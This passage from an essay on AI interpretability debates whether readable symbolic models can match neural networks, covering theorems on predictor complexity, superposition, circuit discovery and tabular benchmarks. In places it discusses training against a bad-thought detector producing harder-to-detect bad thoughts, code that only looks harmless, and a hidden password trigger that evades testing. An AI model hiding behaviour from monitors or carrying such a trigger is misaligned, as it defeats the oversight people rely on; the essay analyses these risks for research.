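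A critic added that a computer is also made of a huge number of simple connected units, its transistors, and people run readable programs on it. 1a3orn replied that a readable equivalent of a network might exist but be impossible to find directly. For example, the loan network from the first section has two intermediate units, each either zero or positive, so we could replace it with a decision tree that has four branches and a simple formula at the end of each. For a network with 100 such units and at least as many inputs, the tree could need 2¹⁰⁰ branches, or about 10³⁰. Searching for such a tree without the network would be hopeless. This supports the search claim in the trade-off argument, but it leaves open whether some much smaller program would do as well.

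1a3orn is right that matrices are easy to inspect. Researchers can copy a network, stop it at any step, read every number and rerun it with one number changed. They can do very little of this with a brain, whose neurons fire at irregular times and whose connections are hard even to measure. But brains are the only other systems we know to be capable of general intelligence, so they are the only comparison available, and an easy one to beat. A reader familiar with neuroscience pointed out one advantage of brains. Their long-range wiring is mostly fixed before birth, so everyone's visual cortex is at the back of the head. In an ordinary network, a function can end up anywhere, or in several places at once, and retraining the network will probably put it somewhere else. 1a3orn agreed that a more modular design would help, but expected there to be limits on how modular a capable system could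 be.

1a3orn predicts that any model that learns to predict text as well as GPT-4 will be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its form, because people write about everything that exists and much that doesn't. If that is right, switching to a symbolic system would make the model little easier to understand.

The clock example is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Few tasks are simpler than adding hours, but Nanda's network still took careful work to decode. The loan network provides another test. Suppose that, instead of h₁ and h₂, it stored their sum s and their difference d. The applicant who was (0.25, 2.5) becomes (2.75, −2.25), and the formula for the score becomes

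score = 1 − 0.9s − 1.1d

This gives 1, as before, and every other applicant would also get the same score as under the original formula. But h₁ had a plausible name, "financial strain", and neither s nor d does. So how a system stores its knowledge can make it harder to understand, even when the knowledge is the same. One interpretability researcher made a similar objection, citing superposition and the untidy representations in real networks, and 1a3orn conceded that the essay had made the work sound too easy.

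Another reader imagined a chatbot that skilled programmers had written entirely in Python. It plays chess with a chess engine, solves equations with an algebra package, and stores facts such as "Penguins live in Antarctica" in a giant list. If someone changes that entry to Canada, penguins start to appear in its poems about Canada. This program would cover as much of the world as a language model does. The complexity of the world would make it too long for anyone to read in full, but people could still find, understand and change any part. We don't know whether such a program could match a language model.

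The world therefore sets a minimum on how much there is to understand, and the form of the system adds to that. 1a3orn compares a network's weights to Tycho Brahe's astronomical tables, which seemed impossible to make sense of until Kepler found simple laws in them. But AI developers, unlike Kepler, can choose how to build the system they study. A better form is worth looking for if the current one adds a lot of difficulty, but we can't determine how much it adds from the thought experiments.

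### What Yudkowsky was complaining about

1a3orn was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky complains that we have no idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of which words a model attends to don't help us tell whether it was planning to kill us.

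Replacing the matrices would answer only part of this complaint. Yudkowsky also expects the concepts inside an AI to be so alien that we would struggle to understand them even if we could see past the numbers. He also warns that developers who train a system against a detector of bad thoughts will partly get bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The same could happen with code. If an automatic search keeps only the programs that reviewers find harmless, some of them will merely look harmless. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in code that seems innocent.

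In 2025, Byrnes discussed a tweet in which Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about billions of inscrutable numbers. Byrnes asked what the alternative was. If the programmers of a better AI wrote facts such as "tires are usually black" into its source code, they would be repeating Cyc. They would need to add entries for kinds of tires that are not black and for tires covered in mud, and then for everything else in the world. If they didn't write such facts into the code, they would need a learning algorithm that discovers the colour of tires for itself. That algorithm might be short and clear, but GPT-3's learning algorithm was too. GPT-3's training code contained nothing about tires, and everything the model learned about them ended up in 175 billion weights.

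Byrnes then considered several things the complaint might mean. If the problem is that the numbers are in matrices, we could store them as a causal graph instead, but learning that node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with weight 0.034 wouldn't help anyone understand the model. If the problem is that there are billions of numbers, a smaller model might be better, but an adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 numbers would have fewer than nine for each word and everything associated with it. Yudkowsky might also have meant that inscrutable numbers were always inevitable and that people should therefore stop building AI, but Byrnes had the impression that Yudkowsky considered them a bad choice.

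The most useful reply was the hope, mentioned in the first section, that a learning algorithm might store what it learns in a known format. People could then read the system at a level between the algorithm and the individual facts. The table compares three kinds of system on this basis.

| | How it acquires knowledge | Format of the knowledge | The fact about tires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyc** | People write it | Known | Readable as a sentence |
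| **Causal graph learned from data** | Readable algorithm | Known | Spread over nodes that nobody has named |
| **Language model** | Readable algorithm | Analysts have to discover it | Spread over weights, with other facts |

A known format would let developers write a tool once and use it on every concept in the system. With a network, they first have to find out how it stores concepts, which may differ from one model to the next. This is an advantage for the learned graph, but Ruthenis's agenda also requires the content to be readable.

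Other participants would have settled for understanding only the system's goals. They would accept a world model that is hard to understand as long as the goals are in a separate part that people can read, and the goals may be much simpler than the world. Researchers who thought about advanced AI before language models often assumed such a separation. Language models don't have it, because the same weights hold both their knowledge and their decision-making. Even in a system with separate goals, those goals would have to refer to things in the world model. If a goal mentions people, somebody has to find the concept of "people" in the world model and check that it matches ours, which is Wentworth's problem again.

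The complexity of the learned content is probably unavoidable. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a program that can learn to predict complex sequences must itself be complex, and Cole Wyeth has argued that even an elegant learning algorithm would turn into something that looks like noise.

### Restricting how the system is built

Connor Leahy, a founder of the AI company Conjecture, defended Yudkowsky's complaint with a rule of thumb from engineering. To make something both complex and secure, engineers restrict how they build it rather than trying to secure it afterwards. Programmers who write software in a suitable language, following strict patterns, can often prove that it is secure. Proving the same about a compiled program found on the internet may be practically impossible. Leahy thinks a network's weights are like that compiled program.

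*Search versus design* argues that how an artefact is built matters because we trust an artefact when we understand how it works, and designed artefacts are easier to understand than those found by search. Designers alternate between building something and reorganising it into separate parts, while evolution and machine learning have no step that keeps the result comprehensible.

Being able to read every part of a system doesn't guarantee that we can predict what it will do. Leahy's example of something simple that is hard to prove was the Collatz conjecture. It says that if you start with any positive whole number, and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 7 gives 22, 11, 34 and so on, and reaches 1 after 16 steps. Every number anyone has tried reaches 1, but nobody in the discussion could point to a proof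 that all of them do. A program that repeats the rule until it reaches 1 takes only a few lines and is easy to read, but reading it doesn't tell us whether it always stops.

Restricting how a program is written can guarantee that it stops. The coding rules of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory require every loop that is meant to end to have a fixed limit on its number of repetitions, so that a tool can check the limit automatically. If we limit the Collatz program to 100 steps, it will certainly stop, but it will be slightly less capable because it can no longer finish the sequence for 27, which takes 111 steps.

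For AI, it is unclear what the corresponding rule would be. "This loop ends" is a property of the code that a programmer can state exactly, but the properties that matter most for safety are about people, such as the difference between advising someone and manipulating them. Byrnes argues that storing knowledge in a graph instead of a network would do almost nothing to show us how to ensure these properties. A system that can learn about cars by watching a street will also learn about the people on it, whatever format it uses. Mayer suggests that limiting the depth of a planning search would give developers better control than limiting the computing power of an opaque network. Byrnes answers that nobody knows how deep a dangerous plan has to be, and that it might be shallower than a useful one.

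Leahy's rule is still good advice for properties that developers can state. For example, they could require that a program has no internet access and enforce this when they build it. But the rule gives no reason to think that a learning system built under such requirements would be as capable as one built without them. Gradient descent has been so successful partly because it can use any solution that works.

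*Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility*, written from the perspective of formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), proposes to simplify the world instead. Proving a layered computer system correct as a whole exposes mistakes in the specifications between its layers, so only the assumptions at the bottom and the specification at the top can still be wrong. A proof about a lightbulb controller is worthless, for example, if the switch it operates starts a fire. The essay argues that people could design places where the assumptions at the bottom hold, such as a fully automatic factory. Its machines would follow marked paths, so they would hardly need vision, and with no people inside they would not need language. The AI could then rely on explicit reasoning, and the difficult questions about what people want would arise only where the factory meets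 the outside world.

If capable systems are hard to understand because the world is complex, as 1a3orn believes, then this is a sensible place to attack the problem. It would suit manufacturing much better than conversation, because a chatbot has to deal with people and their language, which the factory keeps out.

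## What mathematics says about compact, capable and readable models

Several theorems partly address how small a capable model could be and how hard it would be to read, which thought experiments can't determine. People often cite these theorems as proving more than they do.

### A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity

The previous section mentioned a 2006 proof by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, that no short program can learn to predict every sequence up to a high complexity. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* deals with endless sequences of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of such a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence 010101… has a low complexity because a very short program can generate it. A sequence that starts with the results of a million coin tosses and continues with only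 zeros almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to store the results. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between the two languages.

A predictor here is a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data.

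For any predictor, we can build a sequence that it always gets wrong by making each bit the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the bits before it. Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if they are tied. It starts with 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 and the third bit is 1. The sequence is 101010…, which is very simple, yet the predictor gets every bit wrong.

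A program that generates the contradicting sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions to run it and flip its answer. If the shortest version of the predictor has K bits and the extra instructions take c bits, the complexity of the sequence is at most K + c. Now suppose that the predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n. It can't learn the contradicting sequence, so the complexity of that sequence must be greater than n. Therefore

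n < K + c, and so K > n − c

If n is a million and c is 500, the predictor must have more than 999,500 bits. Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough, so this minimum is close to exact.

The theorem applies to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by only zeros, because it makes no mistakes after the tosses end.

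Legg also showed that the sequences that require a complex predictor take an extremely long time to compute. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n bits can be generated by some program in fewer than 2ⁿ steps when n is large. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, discards those whose output doesn't match, and uses the first remaining program, in a fixed order, to predict the next bit. Any predictable pattern in the real world can probably be computed within the 2ⁿ limit, so the theorem doesn't show that a learning program has to start out complex to learn about the world. But this predictor is useless in practice, since after 100 bits it could need about 10⁶⁰ steps for its next guess.

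The theorem also holds if we require predictors to be fast. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so Legg's proof still works for measures of complexity that count running time as well as length. For every fast predictor, there is a sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate and that the predictor always gets wrong.

Another of Legg's theorems shows that once n is large enough, which he puts at around 1,000, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If one could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a predictor and then print it. The predictor would then have a short description, which the first theorem rules out. Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But we can still prove narrower properties, such as that the rule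 list from the first section never refuses a person with no late payments and low debts.

### Why a long description can still be readable

*Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) applies Legg's theorem to the hope of making AI safe by writing "a beautiful algorithm for intelligence". The code that trains a language model is fairly simple, but the trained model that people use is itself a learner, since it can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt. This second learner is powerful and very complicated, as we would expect from the theorem. Wyeth expects even a short algorithm to end up looking like noise, so starting with one might not make the result any safer. Wyeth describes the essay as "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification".

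The comparison with noise comes from a standard fact about compression. The shortest possible description has no patterns left in it, because any pattern could be used to shorten it further. Wyeth suggests that if understanding is a kind of compression, deep knowledge will look like noise from the outside. Gambhir and colleagues make a related comparison between a model's interpretability and the length of its description.

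But the length of a description doesn't determine how easy it is to read. Suppose a phone directory lists a million people with random ten-digit numbers. The numbers alone take about 33 million bits, and no program that prints them could be much shorter, but anyone can look up an entry. Compressing the directory into a zip file makes it shorter but unreadable.

Legg's theorem implies that a predictor general enough to learn every sequence up to a high complexity is too long for a person to step through, so it isn't simulatable in the sense used in the first section. The theorem doesn't rule out decomposability, which is what most advocates of symbolic systems want, because each part of a very long program could still have a clear meaning. Developers also don't have to store knowledge in its shortest form.

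One commenter on the essay thought that understanding an AI often just means knowing how it will kill you, but that a well-understood design could at least block particular failures. For example, an AI with suitable limits on its probabilities could not be manipulated by promises of an enormous but very unlikely reward.

### More features than dimensions

A neural network could store each concept in its own unit, but it can also spread a concept over several units. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of spreading concepts this way to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. With superposition, a network can also represent more features than it has units.

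The simplest case has two units and three features. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, and the three arrows are 120 degrees apart. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which here is −0.5. The network stores an input's features by adding the arrows of those present. To read a feature, it multiplies the total by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. It then replaces negative values with zero, as the units in the loan network do.

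| Features present | Values before removing negatives | Final values |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it recovers both at half strength, and when three are present, the arrows cancel and it recovers none. This arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

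There is much more room in higher dimensions. Take a layer with 4,096 units, a realistic size for a language model. It has space for only 4,096 directions that are exactly perpendicular, but two directions chosen at random are usually close to perpendicular, with a typical overlap of 1/64, or about 0.016. A standard bound on the size of a cap on a sphere gives the chance of a larger overlap. In d dimensions, the chance that two random directions overlap by ε or more, in either the positive or the negative direction, is at most

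2e^(−dε²/2)

For 4,096 dimensions and an overlap of 0.1, this is about one in 390 million. If we choose 28,000 directions at random, they form about 390 million pairs, and the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is just under one. At least one choice of 28,000 directions must therefore have no such pairs, since otherwise the average would be one or more. In general, this argument guarantees that about e^(dε²/4) directions can fit. For overlaps of up to 0.15, that is about 10 billion.

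These are guaranteed minimums, and the true maximums are higher. For instance, if we choose each new direction to avoid all the earlier ones, the same bound guarantees about 390 million directions with overlaps below 0.1.

The overlaps cause interference. When a network reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every other feature that is present. With random directions, the errors are as likely to be positive as negative and partly cancel, so k other features at strength 1 cause a typical error of √k ÷ 64. If 100 of 28,000 features are present, the error is about 0.16, which is small compared with the feature's own strength of 1. If half of them are present, the error is about 1.8, and the reading is useless. The interference is usually tolerable because most features are absent from most inputs, as few texts are about penguins, loans and trigonometry at once.

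This geometry shows only that the room exists. The evidence that training uses it comes from attempts to undo superposition in trained networks, for example with sparse autoencoders. The figure of 10 billion also overstates how many directions a network could use. Reading one arbitrary direction takes 4,096 weights, so reading 10 billion of them separately would take about 41 trillion weights, more than 200 times as many as GPT-3 has.

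We can use the same figures to estimate how much larger a readable network would be. To give each of 28,000 features its own unit, a layer would need almost seven times as many units. Two such layers would need about 47 times as many weights between them if every unit in one were connected to every unit in the other. A developer with a fixed budget would have to accept fewer features. This supports the trade-off argument for one constraint, a separate unit for each concept. But a network could still meet that constraint by being larger, and it would need far fewer extra weights if most of the connections could be removed.

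### Trees, programs and networks for the same function

Symbolic languages also differ greatly in how much space they need. The previous section described how a decision tree with four branches could replace the loan network. In *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2023) prove that an equivalent decision tree exists for every feedforward network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero.

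The tree asks about one unit at a time. Once we know which units are off (their output is zero) and which are on, the rest of the network is only multiplication and addition, so each leaf, or end point, needs just one formula. For the loan network, with L for late payments, D for debt and A for the age of the accounts as before, the leaves are:

| h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1 |
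| off | on | 0.8 − 0.08L + 0.12D + 0.04A |
| on | off | 3 − 1.6L − D + 0.6A |
| on | on | 2.8 − 1.68L − 0.88D + 0.64A |

The applicant with one late payment, debts at 45% of income and six-year-old accounts turns both units on, and the last formula gives a score of 1, as before. The tree also shows that when h₁ is off, the score is always at least 1, because h₂ can only add to it. The lender therefore refuses only applicants who turn on h₁, the unit for "financial strain", which is clear from the tree but was hard to see in the network.

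Aytekin (2022) presents the conversion as a way to address the black-box nature of networks. Villani and McBurney go further and argue that computing the tree lets us fully comprehend the network's overall behaviour. That is plausible for a tree with four leaves, but the number of leaves can double with every unit, so a network with five hidden units can produce a tree with up to 32. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, extend the conversion to networks for images and sequences and write software to carry it out. They concede that the trees may be too complex to understand, so they use them to calculate how much each input matters. They also report that the method may still be too slow and need too much memory for image tasks.

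The tree is sometimes much smaller than the doubling suggests, because many combinations of on and off are impossible. The network with 100 units in the previous section could need 2¹⁰⁰ branches because it had at least 100 inputs. A single layer of 100 units with only three inputs, as many as the loan network has, can produce at most 166,751 combinations. With hundreds of inputs, this limit is too high to help much. Villani and McBurney call it a challenge to find and store all the regions.

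The questions in these trees are also harder to understand than the rules in the first section. The question is now whether 0.8L + 0.5D − 0.3A is more than 1, rather than whether the applicant has made three or more late payments. In a large network, each question could involve thousands of inputs.

Converting a tree into a network takes much less space than the reverse, since the number of units needed is only proportional to the size of the tree. The network can even be far smaller than the tree if the tree's branches share weights. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units can then represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 30 units can represent one with about a billion leaves.

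None of this shows that symbolic systems in general must be enormous. The parity function, which determines whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd, needs a huge decision tree but only a one-line program. For 20 bits, a tree that tests one bit at a time has to test all 20 on every path, because if it skipped one, flipping that bit would change the right answer but not the tree's answer. Every leaf therefore covers only one input, and the tree needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, leaves. The program adds the bits, divides by 2 and returns the remainder.

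| Form | Size for 20 bits |
|---|---|
| Tree that tests single bits | 1,048,576 leaves |
| List of if-then rules for "odd", each testing single bits | 524,288 rules |
| Tree that can test how many bits are 1 | 21 leaves |
| ReLU network with one hidden layer | 20 hidden units |
| Program | 1 line |

The two trees in the table differ only in the tests allowed at their nodes, but one is almost 50,000 times larger than the other. A person given the large tree would have little chance of noticing that it computes something so simple.

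This matters for premise 4 of the trade-off argument, the claim that no readable system good enough for the task exists or can be found. A proof that decision trees must be huge for some task is evidence only about decision trees. Proving that no such system exists would require ruling out readable programs of every kind, and no known theorem comes close to doing this for language or vision. Many models might also fit a given dataset about equally well, and one of them might be readable. This is the Rashomon set argument, which is best tested by comparing models on the same data.

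### Why short explanations are hard to find

Questions about the compact forms can be very hard to answer, even when they seem easy. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies whether we can remove one input from a system without ever changing its decisions. Suppose that a circuit approves a request if x is true and a complicated condition F on 100 other inputs is also true. Then x matters unless F can never be true. To prove that x is unnecessary, we have to rule out all 2¹⁰⁰ settings of the other inputs or find a shortcut through the logic of F.

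Simas proves that this question is coNP-complete for compact circuits, even when there are only two possible decisions. That means a counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that there are none. Most experts think no such method exists.

For decision trees the question is much easier. Each leaf covers a box of input values that all get the same decision. We can remove an input unless two leaves with different decisions have boxes that overlap on all the other inputs. A tree with 1,000 leaves has fewer than 500,000 pairs to check.

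Simas ran this kind of check on a tree that classifies images of digits. Each image had 16 blocks, and each block could take four values. Eleven of the blocks were enough to reproduce every decision on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary across all 4.3 billion possible images. So four of the five blocks that looked irrelevant in the tests affected the decision for at least some inputs. Many of those inputs would never occur in practice, so whether this matters depends on which inputs the system might receive.

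*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many versions of the search for circuits inside networks are NP-hard or worse, which again means that no known method solves every case quickly. Limiting the depth of the network does not remove the difficulty, and in many cases even finding an approximate answer is hard. Some more modest tasks are easy, such as finding a single unit that is active on all the given examples of a concept and inactive on the other examples. It is also easy to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which contains at least one part it can't do without.

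That is a weak guarantee, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show with a small example. It has two input bits, a and b, and six parts. Part 1 copies b, and parts 2 and 3 copy a. Parts 4 and 5 are 1 when a and b differ, and part 6 is always 0. The output is the parity of the six parts, and because the repeated parts cancel, it always equals b. Each of the following circuits gives the same output as the whole:

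| Parts kept | What is guaranteed | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Removing part 1 breaks the circuit | Parts 2 to 5 are unnecessary |
| 1, 2, 3 | Removing any single part breaks it | Removing parts 2 and 3 together does not |
| 2, 4 | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | A smaller circuit exists |
| 1 | No smaller circuit exists | Nothing |

In a network with 1,000 parts, finding the first kind of circuit takes about ten checks, while finding the second kind can take around a million. Finding the smallest circuit by trying every combination would take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ checks. The last two circuits in the table both match the output perfectly but have no parts in common, so a perfect match doesn't show that an analyst has found the only explanation.

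Hadad and colleagues also searched for circuits in small image-recognition networks. The usual method tests a candidate circuit on sample inputs, while theirs uses a program that can prove the circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a region around the samples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the usual method took 0.23 seconds on average, but only 46.5% of its circuits stayed close throughout the region. On images from a taxiing aircraft, only 9.5% did. The circuits with proofs all stayed close and were only slightly larger, averaging 19 parts instead of 16 on CIFAR-10, but each took about 50 minutes to find. Current verification programs can't handle the largest models.

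Designers can make a model easier to check by having its predictions depend on the input only through a small set of concepts. Barbiero and colleagues prove that a person can then confirm their understanding of the model without going through every input. Ten yes-or-no concepts, for example, have only 1,024 combinations to check. Someone still has to check that the model recognises the concepts correctly, and the theorem gives no reason to think that ten concepts would be enough for a difficult task.

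### What hardness leaves open about trained networks

These hardness results show that, if the standard assumptions of complexity theory are right, no method can quickly find the best explanation for *every* network. The networks in the proofs encode difficult logic puzzles, and training may rarely produce anything like them. Training is also hard in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network with just three units is NP-complete, but developers now routinely train networks with billions of weights. They don't need the best possible weights, and the problems they face are not the ones in the proof.

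The same may be true of explanations. Hadad and colleagues' search for the smallest circuits involves solving another NP-complete problem, which they note modern solvers can often do efficiently. An analyst may also accept a circuit somewhat larger than necessary. We have to study trained networks to find out how hard they are to explain.

The results also do not favour symbolic systems in general over networks. Simas's theorem is about compact logical circuits, which are symbolic structures, and the same difficulty would arise for a program that a person could read line by line. The decision tree was easy to check because of its particular form, but trees of that form are far too large for some tasks, such as parity.

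The worst case matters more when someone has an incentive to create it. A programmer could build the example with x and F into a network or ordinary code, so that the system behaves normally unless its input contains a secret password. Testing would almost certainly miss the password. An analyst might notice the part of the system that checks for it, but proving that a system contains no such check can be as hard as the theorems suggest.

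## Readable and opaque models compared on the same data

A direct way to test the trade-off argument is to train a readable model and an opaque one on the same data and compare their errors. This avoids the main weakness of the historical record, which is that people usually wrote the losing symbolic system by hand. Researchers have compared models this way on hundreds of datasets, most of them tables with a row for each case, such as a loan applicant, and a column for each property, such as income.

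### Two cultures and a chart without data

The best-known statement of the trade-off is in a 2001 article by the statistician Leo Breiman about two cultures of statistics. Statisticians in one culture wrote down an equation, usually linear, for how the data might have arisen, and drew conclusions from its coefficients. Those in the other, including Breiman, cared about how well a model predicted new cases. Breiman thought that this second group gave up clarity for accuracy, and wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He had helped to invent CART, a 1984 method for growing decision trees, and the random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

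In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2025) points to a reply to Breiman from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO) and had found no conflict between accuracy and readability. A colleague had trained a neural network with 2,000 weights on one of Hoadley's datasets, and Hoadley's readable scorecard slightly outperformed it. Breiman dismissed Fair Isaac's method as an exception.

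DARPA, the US military's research agency, later announced a programme on explainable AI with a chart that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 neural network and conclude that readable models are less accurate.

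### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, and says they often don't when the data consist of meaningful features. Her most famous example is the prediction of whether someone will be arrested within two years of leaving jail or prison. Many US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors into account. Rudin sets this rule list beside it:

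1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County in Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. Neither is very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time there, and that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right 67% of the time. A long questionnaire also creates more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

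COMPAS is a poor stand-in for an unrestricted network, though. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed it without machine learning, and that people could probably read it if the company published it. She also observes that standard machine learning methods predict arrests about as well as readable ones, however researchers define the outcome, which is more relevant to the trade-off.

The rule list came from a program called CORELS, which looks for the list with the lowest value of

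share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

CORELS scores a list by adding a penalty of λ for each rule to the list's error rate. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules that is wrong 34% of the time totals 0.37. A list of ten rules that is wrong 30% of the time totals 0.40, so CORELS prefers the shorter one. CORELS can also prove that no other list has a lower total, because its theorems let it discard huge groups of lists without trying them. It took less than a minute on the Florida data.

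CART, by contrast, adds whichever condition helps most at each step and prunes the tree afterwards, so it can miss a good tree that requires a less promising first step. Rudin says methods of this kind may use 200 conditions when five would be enough. Breiman's B therefore applies to trees found by one search method, and better trees may have existed.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model gives each column its own curve and adds up the results. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, write it as

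y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, x₁ to xₙ are the columns, and training determines the shape of each curve f. For the lender in the first section, the curve for late payments might add 10 points of risk for one late payment, 18 for two and 20 for three or more. A linear model would have to add the same amount for each additional late payment. Rudin uses the example of age. The risk of a new arrest falls as people get older and then levels off, which a straight line can't show. Anyone can print the curves and see how each column affects the prediction.

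The formula's weakness is that the effect of one column can't depend on the value of another. Suppose that heavy debt adds 20 points of risk for people with new accounts and none for people with old ones. A sum of separate curves has to add the same amount for both groups. Designers can add a term for this pair of columns and display it as a coloured grid, but a table with 100 columns has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a function of three variables is hard to picture.

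The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used model of this type. It builds each curve from many tiny trees that each use only one column, and it can also include terms for a limited number of column pairs.

### Why there is often a simple model among the good ones

Breiman also noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. He used it to argue that members of the first culture could not know that their equation was the true one. Rudin and her colleagues used it to argue against the trade-off Breiman saw between accuracy and interpretability.

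*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines the Rashomon set as all models that perform approximately equally well on a dataset. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of all models under consideration that belong to this set. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that a large set is likely to include simple models. If the good models fill a large enough region, and every complicated model has a simple one close by, then some simple models must fall inside the region. Similarly, any stretch of the number line longer than 0.1 contains a number with just one decimal place. The argument assumes that every complicated model has a simple one close by, and this assumption can fail.

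Random outcomes enlarge the set of models that perform about equally well. Suppose we test two models on 1,000 loans, and they disagree about 50 applicants because the complicated model has learned a pattern that the simple one missed. If the pattern always holds, the complicated model is right about all 50 and gains five percentage points of accuracy. If the pattern only makes an outcome more likely, perhaps 30 of the 50 applicants will behave as the complicated model predicts and 20 as the simple one does, so the gain is only one point. Two equally good models that disagreed on 50 loans would differ by at least that much in about a fifth of such tests.

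Semenova and colleagues add that noise leads analysts to choose from a simpler family of models, because complicated models partly learn the accidents of a noisy training set and so do worse on new data. A larger fraction of the simpler family is close to the best.

Rudin separates noisy problems, such as predictions about loans and arrests, from problems in which the input determines the answer. For example, if a photograph shows a chair, "chair" is always the right label. She accepts that neural networks dominate computer vision and language, which she puts in the second group. But she wrote in 2025 that they had not made significant progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

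### The large benchmarks

The largest study of readable models, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), compares them only with each other. It tested 16 methods on 216 real tables, 137 for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for classification into two classes. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, did best at regression. EBMs had a slight lead in classification, but most methods' results overlapped and no ranking was consistent across datasets. The study capped decision trees at six levels because deeper ones would usually be too large to understand. It classed those trees as simulatable, in Lipton's sense, and EBMs only as decomposable.

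To see what readability costs, we need opaque models in the same contest. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 tables, 38 for classification and 13 for regression, to which developers keep adding models. It reports two main measures. One is the Elo rating, borrowed from chess, which counts how often a model beats the others, by however small a margin. A default random forest gets 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets. The other, as *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives it, is

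gap = (the model's error − the lowest error of any model) ÷ the model's error

averaged over the datasets. The table shows part of the October 2026 leaderboard, which *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces in full with 99 entries.

| Model | Type | Elo | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Readable | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM | Readable | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | Hundreds of trees added together | 1,411 | 17.1% |
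| RealMLP | Neural network trained on each table | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Tabular foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LimiX-2 | Tabular foundation model | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |

Each model in the first four rows is an average of several tuned versions, and an average of several EBMs is a little harder to read than a single EBM.

Rudin's position holds up fairly well when EBMs are compared with LightGBM. The averages imply that LightGBM's error is only about 4% lower than the EBM's, although LightGBM would be expected to do better on 71% of datasets. The gap is wider in regression (16.4% for the EBM and 10.6% for LightGBM) than in classification, where the figures work out at 22.1% and 19.3%. Linear models do much worse than EBMs, which supports Rudin's suggestion that Breiman saw a steep trade-off because the readable models he had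 in mind were too simple.

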